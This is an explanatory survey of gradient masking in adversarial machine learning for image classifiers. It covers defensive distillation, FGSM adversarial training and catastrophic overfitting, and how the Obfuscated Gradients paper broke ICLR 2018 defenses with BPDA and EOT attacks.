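# Gradient masking: how one-step attacks and defenses gave a false picture of robustness

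## What is gradient masking, and why did distilled networks seem robust?

Gradient masking occurs when a machine-learning classifier's gradients don't help an attacker find its errors, although the errors are still there. It mainly causes problems in measuring robustness, because researchers test classifiers by attacking them, and most attacks follow gradients. A classifier with masked gradients can therefore resist nearly all the attacks in a test and still be about as easy to fool as an ordinary one. The classic early example is defensive distillation, a 2015 method of training image classifiers. It appeared to cut the success rate of known attacks from around 90% to around 1%, but later failed against two quite different attacks.

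Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reproduces a well-known one, a photograph of a panda with a faint calculated pattern added, which a classifier labels a gibbon with high confidence. How large a change still counts as slight is a convention. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most an attacker may change the input, usually measured here as the largest change to any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. For some attacks, the change is measured instead by the number of pixels changed, with no limit on how much each one changes.

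To find a harmful change, an attacker usually starts from the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss lists how strongly it would respond to a small change in each pixel. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and takes one step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and x* the altered image. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so each pixel changes by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss, or does not change if its entry is zero. FGSM is a single-step attack, designed for speed. An iterative attack takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the total change within ε. The standard iterative attack is projected gradient descent (PGD).

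All this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and its defense. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs and cannot compute its gradients. The attacker can instead make adversarial examples on their own model, because such examples tend to transfer, meaning that they also fool other models trained for the same task, even models with a different architecture or different training data.

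### Hidden gradients and moved boundaries

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that "construct a model that does not have useful gradients". The term appears in an expanded version of their paper, which has a section on defense strategies and came out in 2017 as *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. The first version, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* (February 2016), lists nothing about defenses among its contributions.

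The nearest-neighbor classifier is an example of gradient masking. It finds the training image closest to the input and returns that image's label. Changing one pixel slightly almost never changes which training image is closest, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. An attacker can still construct a smoothed version of the classifier, which has nonzero gradients, and use it to make adversarial examples, many of which also fool the original. Researchers later coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from how a defense is built.

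A defense can make an attack fail in two ways, and the failure alone does not show which one occurred. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's top label switches from one class to another. If the defense moves the boundary away from an image, so that no point within ε of the image lies across it, the classifier has become more robust at that image. If the defense leaves the boundary in place and only flattens the slope leading towards it, the attacker can no longer use that slope to find the boundary, but the classifier is no more robust.

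In a thought experiment by OpenAI, a classifier that outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" is switched to a mode in which it outputs only "airplane". A tiny change to the image used to change the probabilities slightly, but now it doesn't change the output at all, so the gradient is gone. The switch doesn't make the classifier more robust, because it still labels as a cat every image it labeled as a cat before. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, report that defensive distillation does something similar by accident, as does adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made against it.

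### Defensive distillation

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a final layer called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The constant T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more equal, and lowering it moves the largest towards 1 and the rest towards 0.

Distillation began as a compression method in which a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) turned it into a defense by using two networks of identical design. The defender trains the first network with its softmax at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100. This network then relabels the training images with probabilities, so a sloppy handwritten 7 might get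 the label "60% seven, 40% one". The second network trains on these soft labels at the same high temperature. The defender then sets the second network's temperature back to 1 before using it.

The hope was that soft labels would keep the second network from fitting its training images too tightly and so make it smoother around them. The paper also argued that because each derivative of the softmax carries a factor of 1/T, a higher temperature makes a network less sensitive to its input for fixed logits. But the finished network runs at T = 1, and the argument that it stays less sensitive rests on intuition. The paper said the low sensitivity is "encoded in the weights during training" and so survives the change in temperature, but acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis.

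The argument is weak because it assumes the logits are fixed, and nothing in the training procedure fixes them. If the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network can compensate by producing logits 100 times as large, and training pushes it to do so because that is how it fits its labels.

In a two-class example, let g be the correct class's logit minus the other one. At temperature 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels equals the gradient of g multiplied by −1/(1 + eᵍ). With a gap of 5, the network is 99.3% confident and the factor has a magnitude of about 0.007, which is small but does not prevent an attack. A network trained at temperature 100 needs a gap of about 500 to reach the same confidence, because the softmax divides the gap by 100. If the temperature is then set to 1 without changing the weights, the softmax receives the full 500, and the factor's magnitude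 falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is around 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image.

FGSM fails here only because the gradient is rounded to zero. The attack ignores the gradient's size, so a gradient of 10⁻³⁰ would produce the same altered image as a gradient of 1 if the computer could still represent it. Resetting the temperature does not move the decision boundary, because dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order. Any real robustness in a distilled network must therefore come from the training on soft labels.

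### The apparent success

The early tests did not separate the two effects. Papernot and colleagues used a Jacobian-based attack, which computes the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel, picks the pixels that most favor a chosen wrong class, sets them to an extreme value and repeats. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an attempt failed if changing 112 pixels, about 14% of the image, was not enough. They tried to make the network misclassify each of 100 test images as each of the nine wrong digits. Against an ordinary network, 95.89% of the 900 attempts succeeded. Against distilled networks, the rate fell to 24.67% at temperature 5, 1.34% at 20 and 0.45% at 100, while accuracy on unaltered digits dropped by less than 1.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, distillation at temperature 100 cut the attack's success rate from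 87.89% to 5.11%.

In July 2016 Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, added FGSM. At ε = 0.3 it fooled an undefended MNIST network on 88.03% of the test images and a network distilled at temperature 100 on fewer than 1.5%. (They also restated the earlier result as a fall from 97% to 0.45%. The 97% is the rate from the paper that first presented the Jacobian-based attack.)

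The 2015 paper reported that distillation shrank the gradients used in the attack by factors of up to 10³⁰, and offered this as the explanation for the gain in robustness. But masking would produce small gradients too. The paper also reported that the average share of pixels an attacker had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. These figures measure only what the paper's own attack needed. An attack that finds an adversarial example shows that the nearest one is no farther away, but there may be a closer one that it missed.

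### Carlini and Wagner's repair of the attack

The first refutation also came in July 2016. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) began by asking why the Jacobian-based attack failed. They found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100, so the distilled network had indeed compensated for almost all of the division by the temperature.

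Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax, only when computing gradients for the attack. They also made two smaller changes, scoring pixels with a difference instead of a product and searching single pixels instead of pairs. The modified attack put 96.4% of images into the chosen wrong class, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. They caution that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it suggests that distillation provided little protection.

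One version of the Jacobian-based attack uses the logits rather than the softmax output. Its gradients do not vanish, so saturation cannot explain why it also fails. Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure to its scoring rule, which gives equal weight to all changes in the logits. If one class's logit rises from −100 to −90, its probability stays practically zero, but if the leading class's logit falls from 10 to 0, the output changes greatly. The attack may therefore pass over a pixel that helps the target class because the same pixel also raises the logit of a class with no chance of winning. This defect is present even against ordinary networks, and distillation makes it worse by multiplying the logits by roughly T.

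In a longer paper the same year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built new iterative attacks that minimize a difference between logits, a quantity that does not saturate. These attacks succeeded on every image tried against networks distilled at temperature 100, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The success rate of the old Jacobian-based attack fell steeply as the temperature rose, as in the original work, but the average distance to the adversarial examples found by the new attack did not change with temperature (the correlation was −0.05). This suggests that distillation made the old attack fail without moving the decision boundary farther from the images.

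Distillation did increase the average distance to an adversarial example. For a randomly chosen target class, this distance (Euclidean, over all the pixels) rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The soft labels may therefore have moved the decision boundary somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the fall in the attack success rate from 95% to 0.5%.

Plain FGSM, the best-known single-step attack, fails on distilled networks because the gradients are almost always zero, as in the worked example. If that were the only reason, dividing the logits by T should make the attack work. It did not, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. Saturation is therefore a well-supported explanation for the attacks they repaired, but an incomplete one for FGSM.

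### The substitute model

The other refutation needs no gradients from the distilled network at all, and it shows that FGSM perturbations do fool such networks when someone computes them elsewhere. Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who can send images to a target classifier and sees only the label that comes back. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the target:

1. Collect a small starting set of images, for instance ten of each digit.
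2. Choose a network design suited to the task. The exact choice turned out to matter little.
3. Ask the target for the label of every image in the set.
4. Train the substitute on these labels.
5. For every image x in the set, add a new image x + λ · sign(J(x)), where J(x) is the gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave x. Then return to step 3.

The fifth step keeps the number of queries manageable. It adds new images in the directions that change the substitute's output fastest, because labels for these images give the most information about the position of the target's boundary. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The experiments used λ = 0.1. At the end, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and sends the resulting images to the target.

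They first tried this on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind trained and hosted, without knowing its design. A substitute whose training started from 100 MNIST test images reached only 81.20% accuracy, yet MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84.24% of the adversarial images made using the substitute at ε = 0.3. When they started instead from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy was only 67.00%, and the attack still succeeded 78.72% of the time. A substitute can therefore work without being a good classifier, as long as its decision boundaries are in roughly the right places.

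None of the hosted services offered defensive distillation, so the researchers trained their own distilled MNIST networks at temperatures 5, 10 and 100. FGSM computed directly on these networks failed, as it had before, but FGSM examples made on a substitute fooled them at every temperature. The researchers hypothesized that distillation flattens the gradients near the training images, while the undistilled substitute keeps the gradients that FGSM needs. The saturation example fits this well. A label depends only on which logit is largest, and saturation doesn't change that, so the labels still reveal the decision boundary however flat the probabilities have become.

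Carlini and Wagner got a similar result without any queries. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and required the wrong class to lead by a wide margin in the logits. Nearly all of these examples transferred to another ordinary network once the margin was about 20. Transferring to a distilled network took a margin of 40, at which point all of the examples worked.

### The authors' reply

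Papernot was the lead author of both the paper that proposed defensive distillation and the paper that introduced the term "gradient masking" for its flaw. McDaniel, Jha and Swami worked on both papers. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) concede that the defense fails against transferred attacks and optimization-based attacks, and they attribute the second failure to gradient masking. They propose a variant meant to avoid both failures.

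The variant keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the saturation. The first network labels each training image 20 times, each time with a random subset of its neurons switched off, and the spread of its answers measures its uncertainty. The second network has an additional "outlier" class. Its training labels split the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, with more going to the outlier class when the first network was less certain. An attack then counts as successful only if the network assigns the adversarial example to a wrong class other than the outlier class.

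On MNIST, the new network classified 97.28% of ordinary digits correctly, against 98.41% for an undefended one. It handled a large share of the FGSM-style and Jacobian-based examples as long as the perturbations were fairly small. Papernot and McDaniel also compared direct attacks with attacks transferred from other models, a test the original defense had failed. The two kinds of attack succeeded about equally often, whereas masking would have made the transferred attacks clearly more successful. This is reasonable evidence that the variant's gradients aren't masked, but weaker evidence that it is robust, because all three attacks came from earlier work and the strongest, modeled on Carlini and Wagner's, still succeeded over a range of its settings. Papernot and McDaniel called the evaluation preliminary.

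## Why does training on FGSM examples teach a network to defeat FGSM?

In defensive distillation, masking was a side effect of resetting the temperature after training. Adversarial training can produce masking more directly, because a network trained on FGSM examples can lower its training loss by making FGSM fail.

### Two ways to reach a low loss

Adversarial training solves a problem inside another problem. For each training image x with label y, the inner problem is to find the altered image x′ that gives the highest loss L within the budget. The outer problem is to choose the network h that makes this worst loss low on average:

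minₕ E[ max L(h(x′), y) ], where x′ ranges over all images within ε of x

A network that does well here is robust, at least on its training images, since no image within ε of them has a high loss. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. PGD approximates it well but needs many gradient computations for every training step, so early attempts on large datasets used single-step attacks. With FGSM, the problem becomes:

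minₕ E[ L(h(x*), y) ], where x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(h(x), y))

During FGSM training, the network classifies the altered image and also determines, through its gradient, what that image is. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that at least two different kinds of network can therefore reach a low loss. One is robust and has a low loss on every image within ε, including the FGSM image. The other has a loss so strongly curved near the training images that FGSM's linear approximation is bad. Its loss is then low on the FGSM image but high on other images within ε. They call this second solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behavior its designers didn't intend.

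Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described a different shortcut in 2016, called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label that a network can learn to use. To prevent this, researchers usually compute the perturbation without the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues used the network's own prediction on MNIST and the class it considered least likely on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found masking in both cases. The precaution is weak on MNIST because the network's prediction is nearly always correct. When they set ε to 1, which replaces the whole digit with the perturbation, their FGSM-trained network still classified 43% of the images correctly.

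Testing perturbations on other networks helps separate the two shortcuts. Perturbations computed on the FGSM-trained network were weak on other networks too. If the trained network had only learned to recognize FGSM perturbations, they should still have fooled the others. On MNIST, examples made on the FGSM-trained network fooled an ordinary network of another design 25.4% of the time, while examples made on a version of the first network trained without FGSM examples fooled it 50.7% of the time.

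### A one-pixel example

Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by an amount d between −0.3 and 0.3, so that ε = 0.3. Let the margin be the score of the correct class minus that of the best wrong class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. An undefended network might have this margin:

m(d) = 0.05 − d

The margin falls as d increases, so FGSM steps to d = 0.3. The margin there is −0.25, and the network is wrong. Now suppose training adds a small wiggle around the original image:

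m(d) = 0.05 − d + 3d · exp(−(d/0.02)²)

At d = 0 the slope changes from −1 to +2. FGSM now steps the other way, to d = −0.3, where the margin is 0.35 and the network is more confident in the correct answer than on the original image. Yet the extra term is practically zero once d is more than about 0.05 from the original, so the network still makes errors from about d = 0.05 to d = 0.3. The gradient is now twice as large as before and has the wrong sign, whereas in the distilled network it vanished.

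A random first step avoids the wiggle. The attacker moves the pixel by 0.1 in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and spends the remaining 0.2 of the budget on a gradient step. The slope is back to −1 at both d = 0.1 and d = −0.1, so the second step goes upward, to 0.3 or to 0.1. The margins there are −0.25 and −0.05, so the network is wrong at both. Without a random start, an iterative attack that begins at d = 0 and moves 0.01 at a time gets stuck in a shallow dip near d = −0.01, which illustrates why PGD usually begins from a random point too.

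### Evidence from trained networks

Papernot and colleagues had already tried their substitute-model attack on FGSM-trained MNIST networks. They trained one network at ε = 0.15 and attacked it at ε = 0.4. FGSM examples computed on the network itself succeeded 43.29% of the time, while those transferred from a substitute succeeded 71.25% of the time. The larger attack budget makes some errors unsurprising, but the transferred attack's advantage is a sign of masking. A network trained and attacked at ε = 0.3 misclassified only 0.91% of the direct examples and 1.31% of the transferred ones. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training on small perturbations is a form of gradient masking, but that training on larger ones stops the black-box attack.

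The second half of that conclusion does not hold in general. Tramèr and colleagues also trained an MNIST network at ε = 0.3. Its error rate was 3.6% under direct FGSM, 18.2% on FGSM examples made on an ordinary network of another design, and 34.1% when the attack began with a small random step. The ordinary network had learned from the full dataset and Papernot's substitute had not, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

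The design of the network also matters. In the final version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues report that the most effective transferred attack caused error rates from 8.9% to 32.1% on FGSM-trained MNIST networks of several designs. The network with the 8.9% error rate showed no sign of masking, since direct FGSM caused a higher error rate of 11.6%. Its training randomly dropped input pixels, which presumably made the training perturbations more varied.

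For ImageNet, they tested an Inception v3 network that Kurakin's team had adversarially trained. That team had found that iterative attacks fooled the network but did not transfer reliably from other models, and so expected it to withstand black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues trained a second network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way. The single-step attack here is a variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards the class the network considers least likely. These are the error rates, in percent, at ε = 16/256 (about 0.06):

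| Network | No attack | Direct attack | Strongest transferred attack | Direct attack with random first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 43.8 | 80.0 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0 | 26.6 | 36.3 | 64.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 56.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8 | 21.4 | 31.0 | 37.5 |

The direct attack is much stronger than the transferred one against ordinary networks, as expected, but weaker against adversarially trained networks. It raises the adversarially trained Inception v3's error by less than 5 percentage points over its error on unaltered photographs, which looks like near-complete robustness. But taking a random step before the gradient step raises the error by more than 40 points. This also works better than taking two gradient steps, which causes 58.3% error. On the ordinary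 Inception v3, two gradient steps work better than a random step followed by a gradient step, so adversarial training made the gradient a worse guide for the first step than a random direction.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how good the linear approximation was. The single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the one trained on FGSM examples. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17 with this training, which rules out a flat loss as the reason the single-step attack failed. The trained network's loss is steep and sharply curved near each image, much as in the one-pixel example.

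### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate minimum exists because the network being trained influences the attack it trains on. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training to reduce that influence. Some of the training examples are computed on other networks with fixed weights, and the source changes at random from batch to batch. Making its own gradient useless does not help the network against those examples.

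This reduced the masking. For two Inception v3 networks trained this way, the single-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 7%. The networks also resisted transferred attacks better. Across 20 attacks from models not used in training, Inception ResNet v2's highest error was 27.0%, compared with 34.5% after ordinary adversarial training. The same network placed first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 defense competition, which tested each submission against other contestants' black-box attacks.

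Ensemble adversarial training was never a defense against white-box attacks, since iterative and random-start attacks on the networks themselves worked about as well as before. The black-box results did not last, because they depended on how well the attacks of 2017 transferred. By 2020 other researchers had developed attacks that transfer much better, and the strongest raised the error of every network in the study to at least 78%. In a note added that April, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adversarial training with iterative attacks, which by then worked on ImageNet, had superseded their results.

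### Catastrophic overfitting

If a random first step makes the attack stronger, it might also make single-step training work. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST. After 100 epochs (passes through the training set), their network classified over 90% of the random-start examples correctly but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack. In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter got a similar method to work by tuning the sizes of the random and gradient steps and stopping training early. Their networks were about as robust to white-box attacks as networks trained with PGD, which takes far more computation.

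Wong and colleagues also identified the main danger of such training, catastrophic overfitting. A network can gain real robustness for many epochs and then suddenly lose its resistance to iterative attacks, while its accuracy against the single-step training attack stays high or rises. In terms of the two-minima argument, the network switches from the robust solution to the degenerate one.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and a repeat run with more frequent checkpoints showed that most of the fall happened within 75 batches. Accuracy on unaltered images rose during the collapse. The only warning came 200 to 300 batches earlier, when the training attack's direction began to diverge from PGD's. Afterwards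 the network had 86% accuracy under a 3-step iterative attack, so even some iterative attacks are too weak to detect the collapse.

Pan then moved the weights gradually from a running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout, while accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% of its starting value. This supports the two-minima argument. It also shows that no loss barrier separates the robust and degenerate solutions, so a network can drift from one to the other with little change in the training loss.

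### Competing explanations of the collapse

Pan's explanation is that the weights drift in directions that hardly affect the training loss, so training never corrects them. Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than 8 percentage points. A stronger single-step method collapsed in half of its runs without the reset, but in none of four CIFAR-10 runs with it. Pan notes that with so few runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset also does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

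Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, blame the collapse on the fixed size of the training step. When they tested a collapsed network, trained at ε = 8/255, with FGSM steps of other sizes, its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had apparently learned to classify correctly near the points the training attack reaches, but not between those points and the original image. Their method, SORA, therefore varies the step size from pixel to pixel and shortens the steps where the loss is strongly curved. The benefit depends heavily on the dataset. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, SORA kept a robust accuracy of 35.54%, while N-FGSM, an established random-start method, fell to 1.90%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gap was only about 3 points.

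Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another explanation, close to label leaking, in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They argue that the perturbations come to carry a weak pattern for each class, which the network learns to use. At ε = 16/255, a network trained with random-start FGSM ended with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. When they added a loss term meant to push each perturbation away from the average for its class, the network did not collapse and kept 33.99% accuracy under 10-step PGD. This is decent evidence for class patterns, but their plots show that the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely in the collapsed network, so any such pattern must be a small part of each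 perturbation.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, look instead at how the gradient is spread over the pixels. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, however little that pixel matters. For a gradient g over n pixel values, the angle θ between the gradient and the FGSM step satisfies:

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂ · √n)

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries and ‖g‖₂ is its Euclidean length. If the gradient is spread evenly across the pixels, the cosine is 1. If nearly all of it is in a few pixels, the cosine is close to 0, and FGSM mostly changes pixels where the gradient is close to zero. Mehouachi and Jabari propose that collapse occurs when such concentrated gradients are combined with a per-pixel budget, and they adjust the shape of the budget to the gradient during training.

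They also point out that training with a Euclidean budget did not collapse on CIFAR-10. But that budget was 32/255, and an FGSM step that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has a Euclidean length about 14 times as large. The perturbations therefore differed in size as well as shape, and smaller ones may be safer to train on.

Several of these accounts could be true at once, since a curved loss, patterned perturbations and drifting weights may be different aspects of the same event. Remedies based on quite different theories all reduce collapse, so the success of any one remedy is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

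### How well single-step training works now

With enough precautions, single-step training now nearly matches iterative training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods with the same network designs, training schedule and data, using three random seeds each. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images a network classifies correctly under attack, with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best single-step methods reached about 50% in less than half the time of PGD training with averaged weights, which reached 50.49%. Pan later reported 50.45% on the same test for the method with weight resets.

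Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% in the benchmark. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint that did best against PGD on held-out images, usually one from before the collapse, so this score conflicts less with the collapse Pan reported than it seems to. Random-start FGSM averaged 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points across runs. ELLE, which penalizes curvature in the loss, averaged 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, so a single good run is weak evidence for some of these methods.

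Masking may also persist in milder forms. For most of the single-step methods, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 4 to 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD. For one method, SSAT, it was 13 points lower (38.33% compared with 51.46%), a gap that testing with PGD alone would not have revealed.

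## What did the 2018 "Obfuscated Gradients" paper break, and how?

By the end of 2017, researchers who proposed a defense usually tested it with iterative attacks, which find the errors that FGSM misses on an FGSM-trained network. Gradient masking still reappeared in several new defenses. An iterative attack can move past a misleading gradient at the original image, but it relies on useful gradients at the points it reaches next, and with these defenses there were no useful gradients at any point.

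Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the budget and the assumptions about the attacker that each paper had set. The defenders had taken evaluation seriously. Most of the papers devoted about half their space to it, according to the slides for Athalye and colleagues' conference talk.

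### Is it just gradient masking?

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" only for masking built into a defense, intentionally or not, and not for masking learned in training, as in FGSM-trained networks. Defensive distillation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its masking depends on both the training and the later change of temperature.

The paper defines obfuscated gradients as a special case of gradient masking, which Papernot and colleagues had already described and shown to be a poor defense. In the slides he presented, Carlini answered the objection that this was only gradient masking by arguing that, if it were, seven of the nine defenses would not have relied on it. That is good evidence that researchers did not recognize the problem in its new forms, but it does not show that the problem was a different one, and Carlini later used the older term for one of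 the same defenses. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an attacker who knows which component hides the gradient can work around that component. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adopts the term "obfuscated gradients" and the paper's three types.

Gradients are "shattered" when some step of the defense has no derivative or a wrong one. They are "stochastic" when the defense makes random choices, and they vanish or explode when the defense runs a very long chain of computations. These are the nine defenses and the accuracy that each kept under attack:

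| Defense | What it does | Gradients | Images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to other inputs | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
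| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
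| PGD adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | Not obfuscated | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on examples made on an earlier network | Not obfuscated | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The attack budget was ε = 0.031 (8/256) for most of these defenses and 0.015 for cascade adversarial training. For the input transformations and Defense-GAN, it was measured as a Euclidean distance. Some of the papers also combined their defense with adversarial training, but the table shows each defense alone. The six completely defeated defenses include the two that kept 5% and 9% accuracy, since random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score 10%.

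### Shattered gradients

Many defenses put a preprocessing step g in front of an ordinary classifier f and output f(g(x)). Suppose g rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels of 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so the slope of g is zero and the attacker gets no usable gradient.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around this by treating the two halves of a gradient computation differently. The forward pass computes the classifier's output, and the attacker runs it on the real defense, rounding included. The backward pass carries the gradient from the output back to the pixels, and here the attacker replaces g with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. Since g(x) is close to x in this example, the simplest choice is a function that returns its input unchanged, which has a slope of 1:

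∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

If brightening the pixel from its rounded value of 0.4 would raise the loss, the attacker increases the original value of 0.43 in small steps. The rounded value stays at 0.4 until the pixel passes 0.45, then jumps to 0.5. Because the gradient is only approximate, the attack often needs more steps than usual.

The attack uses the real defense, g, in the forward pass because an attacker who replaced g in both passes would be attacking a different classifier, and might settle on a change that the real g undoes. Athalye and colleagues found that this shortcut was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend.

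In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value is greater than k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted to stop the network from behaving almost linearly, which some researchers considered the cause of adversarial examples. But the encoding changes in jumps, so its slope is also zero almost everywhere.

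For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues used this stand-in for entry k, where x is the pixel value:

τ̂ₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

At x = 0.66 the ten entries are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these up gives the thermometer encoding, 1111110000. The paper mistakenly says to round down, which would give ten zeros. This error does not affect the method, which uses the true encoding in the forward pass and only the slopes of the stand-in in the backward pass. Those slopes are 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the rest. They are a crude guide, because a small change to the pixel can only switch off the sixth entry or switch on the seventh, but they were good enough for the attack.

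The iterative attack that Buckman's team designed for encoded inputs left an encoded network with 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0%, and to 1% at half that ε. When the team also trained a network on examples from its own attack, accuracy under that attack rose to 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. A network trained with PGD and no encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made adversarial training worse. Athalye and colleagues blame the weak attack used in training, which would make this similar to the FGSM problem, with a weak iterative attack in place of FGSM.

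BPDA also worked on the input transformations that Chuan Guo and colleagues had proposed for ImageNet. The identity function was an adequate stand-in for JPEG compression and for storing each pixel with fewer bits. Another transformation, image quilting, makes random choices as it rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images, so the attack on it also averaged over the randomness. The strongest of these defenses had kept over 60% accuracy in Guo and colleagues' tests, but the new attacks made the classifier assign every image to a wrong class that Athalye and colleagues had picked at random.

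Breaking the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality took no new technique. The detector compares an input's distances to its nearest neighbors inside the network. Its creators, who had not meant it as a defense, had tried to fool it by adding its score to the attack's objective. They failed because the gradient shows how to move relative to the current neighbors, but the neighbors change as the input moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

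### Stochastic gradients

If a defense transforms the image at random before classifying it, a gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), a method that Athalye had published with other colleagues in 2017, aims instead at the average output over all the draws. It rests on this identity, where t is a transformation drawn at random:

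∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

The gradient of the average equals the average of the individual gradients, so an attacker can sample a few transformations at each step, compute a gradient for each and average them. The estimate is noisy but correct on average, so the errors largely cancel over many steps.

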